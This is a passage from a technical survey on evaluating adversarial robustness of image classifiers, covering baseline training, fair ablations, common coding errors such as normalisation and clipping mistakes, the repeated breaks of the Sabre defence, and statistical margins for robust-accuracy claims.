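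Giving one class a probability of 1 removes the standard classifier's gradient, so Bai and colleagues attacked the model through a smooth substitute. The substitute also let most of the gradient bypass the transformation of the robust scores. On CIFAR-100, leaving out that bypass raised the measured accuracy from 41.80% to 42.97%, and Square Attack then found 12 vulnerable images that the gradient attacks had missed, compared with none when the bypass was included. Finding none is good evidence against gradient masking, although the attack and the defence come from the same team.

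The combined model has more resources than its robust component alone, with 499.5 million parameters compared with 267.2 million, about 25% more computation per image, and extra training data for its standard component. Bai and colleagues made a closer comparison with two WideResNet-34-10 networks, one undefended and one trained with TRADES. On 1,000 images, the combined model's curve was better than that of TRADES models trained with different weights. Enlarging a TRADES network to the same total size did not improve it, but Bai and colleagues had not adapted the training schedule to the larger size.

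Bunzel reports that *MixedNUTS* has the smallest gap in clean accuracy to the best undefended model, at 4.27 points. That gap implies a clean accuracy of 95.23%, but Bai and colleagues list that figure for an earlier combined model with 68.06% robust accuracy.

### Effective robustness under distribution shift

Researchers who study distribution shift have a similar problem. When they test classifiers on images collected differently from the usual test set, one classifier may do better than another simply because it is more accurate in general. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) corrected for this with a measure they call effective robustness.

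They plotted the accuracy of 78 standard ImageNet models on the usual test set against their accuracy on shifted ones. After a logit transformation, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, the points lay close to a straight line. Let $b(x)$ be the accuracy on the shifted images that this line predicts for a model with usual accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model exceeds the prediction:

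$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-b(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{usual}}(f)).$$

In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the usual test images to 75% on shifted images, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points rather than 5. If standard models with 80% usual accuracy typically reached 68% on the shifted images, and those with 90% reached 80%, the first model's effective robustness would be +7 points and the second's would be −4.

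A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice, so Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in a given model's accuracy on shifted data after a defence is added. On a test of small changes between video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points because they had lost so much accuracy overall. Evaluators of adversarial defences should likewise check that robust accuracy has risen, as well as whether it exceeds the level predicted from clean accuracy.

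The correction does not carry over directly to adversarial attacks. Undefended models have robust accuracies near zero whatever their clean accuracy, so almost every defence would show a large gain over a line fitted to them. The prediction has to come from other defended models, and it depends on how those models differ. Strengthening a defence often lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy. Better data and larger networks can raise both, as they probably did between the best-known model of 2018 and the top model on the leaderboard in April 2026. A line fitted to the whole leaderboard would mix these effects.

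Even for distribution shift, the prediction depends on the training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits one line to models trained on ImageNet and another to models trained on YFCC-15M. Adversarial evaluation has the further difficulty that a model's robust accuracy can fall when someone finds a better attack, whereas its accuracy on a fixed set of shifted images stays the same.

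### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Designers sometimes defend a loss of clean accuracy by arguing that robustness makes it unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known argument for this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the argument uses an artificial dataset with two classes. One feature of each input equals the label, apart from occasional errors. The many other features are only weakly related to the label, averaging slightly above zero for one class and slightly below zero for the other.

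Suppose, for example, that the reliable feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features averages +0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of that mean is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can turn +0.03 into −0.03, which cuts this classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Exceeding 95% on clean inputs requires using the weak features, which the attacker can reverse.

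Yang and colleagues reply that real image datasets do not have this structure. The two artificial classes overlap, and the proof works only if an attacker can move each weak feature by at least the distance between the class averages. CIFAR-10's classes are well separated at 8/255, so they attribute the trade-off to current training methods.

Their measurements suggest that those methods fall short in generalisation. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of training images correctly when they were clean and about 93% under PGD. On test images, its accuracy was 83.51% clean and 43.51% under PGD. The network could therefore represent a function that was accurate and fairly robust on the training images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with a weight of 6 from 84.46% to 84.69% and its accuracy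 under attack from 48.58% to 52.32%. For ordinary adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.69 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 0.44 points.

Park and colleagues object that separation between classes is not enough, because a test image may still be closer to a training image from another class than to any from its own. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier is perfectly accurate if classes are both well separated and tightly clustered, but CIFAR-10's classes are not tightly clustered. Images within a class can be 1.0 apart, the largest possible L-infinity distance and almost five times the smallest distance between classes. A nearest-neighbour classifier using L-infinity distance misclassified 81.77% of test images (the table labels this figure as accuracy, but the text treats it as an error rate). They conclude that the trade-off is inherent in the pixel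 space.

The failure of one classifier based on pixel distance does not show that every accurate classifier must be fragile. *MixedNUTS* suggests that better use of existing models can avoid some of the loss in clean accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 3.31 points below that of its standard component. No current CIFAR-10 result shows that the remaining loss is unavoidable, so a designer who gives up clean accuracy for robustness has to show that the baseline could not have made the same trade.

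## Is the baseline as strong as it could be?

Readers have to check how the designers trained the baseline, because a stronger attack cannot reveal poor training. The robust accuracies reported for the defence and the baseline may both be correct, with the poorly trained baseline really being less robust.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) describe the best-known case in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They repeated ordinary adversarial training with PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and measured robust accuracy throughout. After 100 passes through the data, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. Shortly afterwards, the model reached 56.8% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. With further training, the loss on attacked training images kept falling, but accuracy on attacked test images dropped to 48.6%. Rice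 and colleagues call this robust overfitting. Networks trained without an attack rarely get worse in this way, so designers were used to training for as long as possible.

Early stopping largely explained the well-known gain of TRADES over ordinary PGD training. The TRADES paper reported 56.6% robust accuracy for a model trained with early stopping. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They then stopped PGD training early and obtained 57.7%, using the same architecture and 20-step attack as the TRADES paper. Comparing early-stopped TRADES with PGD training run to the end would have shown an advantage of about eight points for TRADES. With early stopping for both, TRADES was 1.1 points behind.

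Rice and colleagues also tried to reduce overfitting with weight decay, an L1 penalty and two kinds of data augmentation. None of these worked better on its own than early stopping.

Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point without using the test images. They held out 1,000 training images and kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that did best on them. On a smaller network this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint on the test set. Selecting without the test images therefore lowers robust accuracy very little, but designers have to apply the same rule to the baseline. *Robust Alignment* (2026), for example, averages three runs, using the checkpoint from each with the highest accuracy under PGD-10.

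### Settings that outweigh the claimed gains

Early stopping is one of many settings that differ between papers. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings used in 21 papers on adversarial training. Only two stopped training early. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. The batch size (the number of images per update) ranged from 32 to 256, and training lasted between 30 and 300 passes over the training data.

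Pang and colleagues then changed one setting at a time, always keeping the checkpoint that did best under PGD-10. The optimiser in the table is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Robust accuracies are from AutoAttack, except in the batch-size row, which uses PGD-10.

| Change | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.87% to 86.07% | 46.43% to 52.19% |
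| Batch size from 512 to 128 | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.29% to 86.07% | 50.17% to 56.60% |
| Label smoothing from 0 to 0.2 | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.07% to 86.09% | 52.19% to 53.00% |
| Optimiser from AdamW to SGD with momentum | ResNet-18 | 81.68% to 82.52% | 42.39% to 48.51% |
| Larger network | ResNet-18 to WideResNet-34-10 | 82.52% to 86.07% | 48.51% to 52.19% |

Changing the weight decay shifted robust accuracy by 5.76 points, more than moving to a much larger network did. It barely changed clean accuracy, so matching two models on clean accuracy would not have revealed the difference. Most of the disadvantage of a batch size of 512 came from an unsuitable learning rate, since the model reached 55.49% when Pang and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

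Their results also show how much of TRADES's advantage depends on weight decay. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for a WideResNet-34-10 with otherwise equal settings.

| Weight decay | PGD training | TRADES | Advantage of TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% | +2.22 |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% | +1.64 |

A paper that trained TRADES with the higher weight decay and the baseline with the lower one would report a gain of 5.11 points. If the two values were swapped, TRADES would seem 1.25 points worse than the baseline, even though both comparisons could use the same architecture, data and attack. With equal weight decay, TRADES keeps a small advantage under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is about two points lower. Rice and colleagues did not find such an advantage under PGD.

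### Weight averaging, extra data and computing time

Another common addition is weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the parameters during training and uses it as the final model. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods of fast adversarial training and includes results with and without weight averaging. Most of these methods save time by creating each training attack with a single gradient step. Pan and Yao reimplemented them all in one codebase and trained each on the same ResNet-18 with three random seeds, using 100 passes over the training data and no added data.

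| Method, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 s |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |
| NuAT, single-step | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 s |
| LIET, single-step | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. LIET is 5.66 points ahead of PGD training without weight averaging, but 0.50 points behind PGD training with weight averaging. They write that they applied weight averaging to every method, which doesn't fit with reporting PGD training both with and without it. If the single-step methods had averaging, PGD training with averaging is the fair baseline, and none of them beats it on CIFAR-10. The results do support the claim that a single-step method can reach almost the same robustness in less than half the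 time.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* claims a 0.46-point gain in AutoAttack accuracy over LIET, but NuAT scores higher than LIET in this benchmark. The lead over NuAT, which the paper also reports, is 0.35 points. The new method's accuracy of 50.45% is level with that of averaged PGD training, which takes several times as long.

The new method includes a guard against catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robust accuracy to near zero that can happen in single-step training. Half of the runs without the guard collapsed, and none of the four runs with it did. The guard never came close to triggering in healthy runs, so it makes training reliable but does not explain the 0.35-point difference.

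Extra data can have a larger effect than any of these training methods. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which raised the best robust accuracy of their smaller network from 53.3% to 59.8% under PGD. If only the new model is trained on such data, readers cannot tell how much of the gain comes from the new method.

A baseline given the same images may also need new training settings, because more data can change which settings work best. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) found that, without synthetic images, a run of 400 passes reached its best checkpoint before pass 90. With 20 million synthetic images, the best checkpoint came at the end, and short training left the network underfitted. A baseline that keeps its old stopping point would therefore waste much of the added data. Pan and Yao also warn that a very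 large synthetic set may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate robust accuracy.

Few groups can retrain the largest baselines. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports that training the leading CIFAR-10 network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Designers without that much compute can compare their method with a well-trained baseline on a smaller network and limit their claim to networks of that size.

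Tuning effort is harder to compare because papers seldom report it. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a fast training method, reports spending at least as much time tuning many of the baselines as its own model. It kept the original authors' settings on established datasets. This is useful, though the number of settings tried for each method would be easier to check.

### Removing only the new component

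To find out what a component contributes, designers can run an ablation, in which they train the model again without it. A fair ablation has these steps:

1. Fix the architecture, training data, number of passes and rule for choosing a checkpoint.
2. Tune the model with the component and the model without it separately, trying the same number of settings for each on held-out images.
3. Train both models with the same set of random seeds.
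4. Attack both until their accuracies level off, and report the average difference and its spread across seeds.

With $m$ seeds, the estimated effect is

$$\hat\Delta=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\hat R_{\text{with},j}-\hat R_{\text{without},j}\big).$$

The second step requires tuning each method with equal effort, even if they end up with different settings. Pan and Yao apply weight averaging and label smoothing to every method and argue that these additions therefore favour none. But an addition can help one method more than another. Weight decay, for example, improved PGD training by 3.47 points and TRADES by 2.89. Using the same settings for every method prevents deliberate favouritism, but those settings may still happen to suit the new method better.

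Running several seeds matters most when training is unstable. One method in Pan and Yao's benchmark, ELLE, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. A single run of such a method could make it look competitive or useless.

If the component adds parameters or training time, the baseline needs an equivalent addition, such as a wider layer or more passes. Otherwise the ablation also measures the effect of the extra resources.

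### Crediting earlier defences

Papers should report an earlier defence's accuracy under the strongest known attack, even if its designers published a higher figure. Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a negative goal, because a defence is effective only if no attack can bypass it. If a later attack within the threat model lowers the defence's accuracy, the lower figure should therefore replace the published one.

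DUCAT, for example, had 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack but 29.52% under an attack that accounted for its dummy classes. A new defence that keeps 45% under equally thorough attacks is 15.5 points better than DUCAT, but it would look 13.6 points worse if compared with the AutoAttack figure. Using that outdated figure would penalise designers who test their own model properly.

The new model also has to be tested against attacks as strong as those used on the old one. Rice and colleagues used a version of PGD slightly stronger than the one used for TRADES. It lowered their model's accuracy under attack from 57.7% to 56.8% and the TRADES model's from 56.6% to 55.0%. Their model therefore leads by 1.8 points under the same attack, but comparing their 56.8% with the published 56.6% for TRADES would have shown a lead of only 0.2 points.

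The strongest attack determines the robust accuracy of a released model, but that figure can understate the training method, because someone may later train a better model with the same method. When Pang and colleagues raised the weight decay for TRADES, its AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 rose by 2.3 to 3.8 points, depending on the network and other settings. A paper that claims to improve on TRADES as a method has to beat the retrained version.

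### Three comparisons from 2026

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) come close to a fair ablation in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Their method applies stronger label smoothing to training images that are hard for the network. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 with PGD for 90 passes, then continued training either unchanged or with one of several additions, including uniform label smoothing with the same average strength as their method.

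| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the hardest 10% of images | 86.44% | 52.56% |
| Uniform label smoothing | 86.96% | 51.99% |
| Smoothing by difficulty | 87.13% | 54.03% |

The attack is Adaptive Auto Attack, a different method from AutoAttack. Uniform smoothing added only 0.19 points, so the gain of 2.23 points comes mainly from concentrating the smoothing on hard images. The baseline looks well trained, since its robust accuracy is close to the 52.19% that Pang and colleagues reached under AutoAttack with a somewhat deeper network. The gain fell to 1.11 points on a stronger baseline, TRADES, and to 0.55 points when TRADES also included adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the parameters during training.

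Lee and colleagues get their highest result with PGD training, 55.91%, by combining smoothing by difficulty with weight averaging. They compare this with 53.49% for averaging combined with knowledge distillation, which trains a network on another network's outputs. They don't compare it with PGD training that uses averaging alone. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training scored six points higher with averaging, so averaging might account for much of the difference between 51.80% and 55.91%.

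*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lacks the most important control. The paper adds a distance-based classifier to frozen, published robust networks and trains the classifier on adversarial examples, for one pass on CIFAR-10. It then compares the result with the original networks, which did not get this extra training. The gains of 1.6 to 5.6 points could therefore come from the distance rule, the extra training or both. Giving the original last layer the same extra pass would separate the two effects.

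The paper's ablation, on ImageNet only, does not fill this gap. The complete method raised robust accuracy from the original network's 58.3% to 60.6%. Replacing the distance rule inside the new classifier with an ordinary scoring layer lowered it to 55.3%. That 5.3-point drop is more than twice the complete method's gain, and it leaves the altered version less robust than the original network. The replacement probably damaged a classifier designed around distances, which would make the drop an unreliable measure of the distance rule's contribution.

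*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes a randomised model built without adversarial training. It reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's version for randomised models, with 20 gradient samples per step, and claims a gain of 5.34 points over the best reported result for such defences. It also states that the methods it compares differ in architecture, test-time computation and attack implementation. The 5.34 points therefore include the effects of these differences as well as that of the new training method. Pang and colleagues changed robust accuracy by more than 5.34 points by adjusting only weight decay.

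## Which mistakes are common in CIFAR-10 evaluations at 8/255?

A comparison with a well-trained baseline can still be wrong because of coding mistakes. Some change how far the attack may alter an image, and others change the model or its gradients. Few can be detected from the accuracy a paper reports.

### Pixel scales and normalisation

Classifiers take inputs on different scales. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) lists several conversions, which map pixel levels from 0–255 to 0–1, to −0.5–0.5, to −1–1, or to a scale that depends on the training images. A bound of 8/255, about 0.031, equals eight levels if the values run from 0 to 1, but four levels if they run from −1 to 1. If they run from 0 to 255, it equals 0.03 levels, and the attack can hardly change the image. If the bound is set to 8 on values between 0 and 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other.

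Normalisation causes a similar error that is harder to notice. Many CIFAR-10 classifiers subtract the mean $\mu$ of each colour channel and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma$. This multiplies every difference between two images by $1/\sigma$, so the bound has to grow too:

$$x_{\text{norm}}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}.$$

The first two rows of the table come from *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), and the rest follow from them.

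| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4914 | 0.4822 | 0.4465 |
| Standard deviation | 0.2470 | 0.2435 | 0.2616 |
| Correct bound after normalisation | 0.127 | 0.129 | 0.120 |
| Levels allowed if the bound stays at 8/255 | 1.98 | 1.95 | 2.09 |
| Lowest valid value after normalisation | −1.99 | −1.98 | −1.71 |
| Highest valid value after normalisation | 2.06 | 2.13 | 2.12 |

Applying the 8/255 bound after normalisation tests the model at about 2/255, while applying the converted bound of 0.127 to ordinary pixel values allows each value to change by 32 levels instead of 8.

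*RoBIC* (2021), a robustness benchmark, calls it a mistake to measure changes to an image after normalisation, because the attacker supplies an image and the normalised values exist only inside the model. The easiest way to avoid this error is to make normalisation the model's first layer, so that the attack works on values from 0 to 1. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of financial images, instead defines the bound on the raw pixels, then converts both the bound and the clipping limits for models that take normalised inputs.

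The normalisation also has to match the one used in training. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) found that an earlier evaluation had scaled the inputs of two motion-estimation networks to between −1 and 1, although the networks had been trained on a different scale. Correcting this greatly reduced the networks' errors with and without an attack, though one was still vulnerable.

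### Clipping and rounding

Without clipping, an attack can lower a pixel from level 2 to level −6, which no image file can store. Errors on such inputs should not count, so leaving out the clipping makes the model look less robust than it is. Clipping to the wrong range is worse. If the attack clips normalised values to between 0 and 1, it raises every red value below level 125 to 125 and lowers every one above 188 to 188. Many pixels then move much further than eight levels.

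Clipping can also weaken a test with random noise. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) points out that clipping usually shrinks the noise, so the attack doesn't use its whole budget, and gives a method for scaling the noise so that it has the right size after clipping. This matters most for distances such as L2, which add up the changes to all the pixels.

PGD often returns fractional pixel levels, but *RoBIC* requires an adversarial image to be a real image with whole levels. At 8/255, rounding to the nearest level cannot break the bound, because the original levels and the limit of eight are whole numbers. Rounding can undo an error, however, since an image that fools the model with a pixel at 125.4 may not fool it at 125. Robust accuracy as usually defined includes fractional values, so a paper may report either version if it states which. Cutting off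 the fraction instead of rounding is a mistake in both versions, because it turns 127.99 into 127 and can remove almost a full level from the attack's change to a pixel.

### Layers left in training mode

One mistake is to run the attack with the model in training mode, where batch normalisation and dropout behave differently than they do in use. A batch normalisation layer then rescales an image's internal values by the mean and spread of the current batch, so the label of one image can depend on the others. Each pass may also update the layer's stored statistics, which changes the model during the attack. With dropout, each PGD step follows the gradient of a slightly different network.

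This mistake helped inflate the robust accuracy that Sarkar and colleagues claimed for their training method. Evaluators can check for it by classifying the same clean images twice, changing the order and batch size the second time. A deterministic model should give each image the same scores both times, apart from tiny rounding differences.

### Four breaks of Sabre

Code can also give the attack the wrong gradient. This happened repeatedly with Sabre, the 2024 defence that filters an input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Sabre's paper reported impossible results, such as higher accuracy under attack than without an attack.

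The evaluation code wrapped the filter in BPDA, a substitute for missing gradients. But the filter already had a useful gradient, and the wrapper replaced it with a worse one. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line. Accuracy on MNIST at a bound of 0.3 then fell below 5%, and to 0% when he raised the number of attack steps from seven to 100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also fell to 0%.

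According to Carlini, Sabre's designers accepted this result and released new code with a rounding step that their paper had not described. For CIFAR-10, it rounded each pixel value to one decimal place. They had tried to make the rounding differentiable. With $u$ as the pixel value multiplied by ten and $c$ as a constant, their code calculates

$$\lfloor u\rfloor-c\,u+(0\text{ or }1),$$

where $\lfloor u\rfloor$ is $u$ rounded down. The rounded value rises in jumps as $u$ rises, but the slope between jumps is $-c$. The computed gradient therefore pointed the wrong way almost everywhere, and PGD moved away from the adversarial examples. This time BPDA was the right tool, and adding it raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 100%. Carlini had trained the attacked model himself with the designers' code, because they had not provided one.

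Carlini emailed the designers six times in six weeks for details of a further fix and asked the conference's programme chairs for help. In late May 2024, the designers released a trained CIFAR-10 model and a third version of the defence, with about 300 lines of changes. This version rounded the filter's inputs to eight levels without any smoothing, so the gradient was exactly zero, PGD made no progress, and the defence seemed to have 90% robust accuracy. When Carlini switched the rounding off during the attack and back on for the final test, accuracy fell to 0%.

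The fourth version, from 4 June, removed the rounding. The designers said this matched their original experiments, although they had earlier called rounding a necessary part that they had left out by accident. Their own PGD attack now raised accuracy to 100%, whereas the paper reported 93%. Since following the gradient made the model more accurate, Carlini reversed the sign of the step size, and accuracy fell to 4%. He does not know why the gradients pointed backwards. The designers had not checked the adversarial examples he sent them. He demonstrated what seems to be the same break in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, where changing one character reduced a defence's accuracy under attack from 100% to 5%.

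The designers replied that by "adaptive attacks" they had meant choosing the most suitable of several existing attacks for each image. They considered attacks designed against Sabre outside the scope of their paper, and gradient-free attacks outside its threat model. Carlini answered that an attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them. The designers accepted the theoretical limit on accuracy at a bound of 0.5, but said it does not guarantee that an attack will find the necessary perturbations. That is true of attacks in general, but submitting a plain grey image is a known attack that works at this bound.

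### Gradients through a long random process

Approximating the gradient, even in good faith, can also weaken an attack. Diffusion-based defences such as DiffPure clean an image in many random steps, and storing all of them for the backward pass takes a lot of memory, so evaluators have often used an approximate gradient. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoid this by saving only the intermediate images and the noise, then recalculating one step at a time during the backward pass. This takes longer but gives the exact gradient.

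*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also used exact gradients, running PGD with ten gradient samples per step. DiffPure's accuracy was 55.96% instead of the claimed 70.64%, and the accuracy of GDMP, a similar defence, fell from 90.10% to 40.97%.

Random defences create a second problem. An attack that checks the label at every step may find an error through the Nag Factor alone. Counting that error as a success makes the model look less robust than it is. But if the attack stops perturbing the image at that point and the evaluator then tests the image again, the model will probably label it correctly and look more robust than it is. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports a bug in the version of AutoAttack for randomised models that overestimates the robustness of diffusion-based defences. Once the bug was fixed,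 AutoAttack gave results similar to PGD's.

Du and colleagues measured the opposite error on DiffAttack, an earlier attack on DiffPure. The DiffAttack paper reported 46.88% accuracy under attack. When Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack and tested the final images separately, accuracy was 55.49% with one cleaning run per image and 61.57% with 50 runs combined. Their own attack, tested in the same way, gave 45.69% and 42.75%. The original and rerun DiffAttack figures may come from different images, since the clean accuracies differ slightly, so counting the first success may not explain the whole change.

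*Stochastic Security* (2020) proposes judging a random defence by its average prediction over many runs, which is nearly deterministic. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) instead used a fixed set of noise vectors for each attack, so that repeated attempts could not succeed by chance. Both are fair tests of a system that averages or fixes its noise. If a deployed system answers after a single random run, repeated attempts can still succeed by chance, which is called the Nag Factor. *Keep It Real* (2025) shows the difference for a diffusion-based defence by plotting both the accuracy at each step and the share of images never misclassified up to that step.

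### How many images are enough?

Attacks on diffusion models are so slow that evaluators often use only part of the test set. If they choose $n$ images at random and measure an accuracy of $p$, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

| Measured accuracy | Images | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 100 | ±6.1 |
| 50% | 60 | ±12.7 |
| 50% | 512 | ±4.3 |
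| 50% | 1,000 | ±3.1 |
| 50% | 10,000 | ±1.0 |

The first row is close to the final result for Ensemble Everything Everywhere. Its evaluators averaged ten runs on the same 100 images, which reduces the error from the model's randomness but not from the choice of images.

Evaluations of diffusion-based defences commonly use a sample of 512 images. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) attacks 512 images with 200 steps and 20 gradient samples per step, or 4,000 gradients per image. *NADD* (2026) uses 512 images for robust accuracy but the whole test set for clean accuracy. It cites earlier work that found no significant difference between such a subset and the full set. But the margin of error with 512 images is more than four points, so that comparison could easily miss a difference of two or three points, which is as large as many claimed gains. Reporting clean accuracy on the same 512 images would at least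 make the two accuracies comparable.

Testing two models on the same images makes a comparison more precise, because images that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the new model gets right under attack, and $c$ the number that only the baseline gets right. The margin on the difference is

$$1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

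If two models are tested on the same 1,000 images, and only the new model is right on $b=60$ of them and only the old model on $c=40$, the new model leads by 2.0 points with a 95% margin of error just under 2.0. If each model were tested on a separate set of 1,000 images and had an accuracy near 50%, the margin would be about 4.4 points, and the same lead would be poor evidence of a gain.

The simple margin-of-error formula for a single accuracy fails near 0% and 100%. If a model gets none of 100 attacked images right, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, a better approximation, runs from 0% to 3.7%. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents that read web pages, uses Wilson intervals for attack success rates. For differences in accuracy, it uses a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test items and compares both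 systems on each sample. None of these intervals accounts for adversarial examples that the attack missed, so a broken attack on all 10,000 images can give a narrow interval around the wrong accuracy.

### Choosing a checkpoint on the test set

Designers who test many checkpoints and report the best one partly select for luck. If 20 checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 50% and their sampling errors are independent, the best will score about 53% on 1,000 images and about 50.9% on 10,000. Real checkpoints from one training run share many errors, so the bias is usually smaller, as it was for Rice and colleagues. Even a small bias matters when a paper claims a gain of a fraction of a percentage point.

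When designers choose a checkpoint, the attack they use can matter more than the images. If they pick the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10, they may pick the one with the most gradient masking. They can avoid this, and avoid selecting on the test set, by choosing on held-out images, checking the leading candidates with a stronger attack, and using the test set only once.

### Is 100% possible?

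Even a correct evaluation may use labels that no longer fit the attacked images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, came to this question by asking how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For synthetic images as good as real ones, one formula is

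$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The other symbols are constants estimated from the training runs. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but $E$ remains. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. Their best model, the leaderboard's top network, took over $10^{21}$. The formulas were useful at a smaller scale, since they led to a network with 79 million parameters that beat an older one with 267 million by about a point for the same training compute. The 90% limit is a much longer extrapolation, and it applies only to this way of training.

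To see whether people have a similar limit, three members of Bartoldson's team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best model. Their average accuracy was about 64%, some 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. If people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy on the full test set is 90.46%. With GPT-4 as a fourth rater, the team classed 727 images as invalid because too few raters recognised the original class. Fort had shown two such images to an audience, and this study suggests that they make up about 7% of the test set when this particular model is attacked. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the model.

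Three raters from one team are too few for a precise estimate. The attack was designed to fool the network, so an attack aimed at people might lower their accuracy further. The attack would produce different images against a different network, so evaluators can't remove the same 727 images for every model.

This limit is compatible with the 100% ceiling that follows from the distances between CIFAR-10 images. A classifier could keep the original label throughout every ball, but it would then have to label some pictures as a horse, for example, when people see something else. Invalid images also do not explain why networks do worse than people. Without them, Bartoldson and colleagues put their model at 79.49% and people at 96.46%, a gap of 17 points, which is almost the same as the gap on all images. Salvatore and colleagues also maintain that networks are still far less robust than human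 vision.

### Other kinds of perturbation

A correct result at 8/255 covers only L-infinity changes, where each pixel value moves by at most eight levels out of 255. With an L2 bound of 0.5, an attacker can change one pixel value by 127 levels if the others stay the same. Rotating an image slightly can also change many values by more than eight levels. For defences claimed to be robust in general, Carlini and colleagues recommend also testing with rotations and shifts, common image corruptions, and random noise of increasing strength, and not training on any of these tests.

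Averaging robust accuracy over several types of attack can hide a serious weakness. If a model has 70%, 65% and 40% robust accuracy under three types of attack, the average is 58%. An attacker who can choose the type for each image can reduce accuracy to 40% or lower.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness across several distance measures for leading CIFAR-10 models. The size of such a gap depends on the bound chosen for each measure, and 8/255 in L-infinity has no natural equivalent in L2. The paper also cites MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing.
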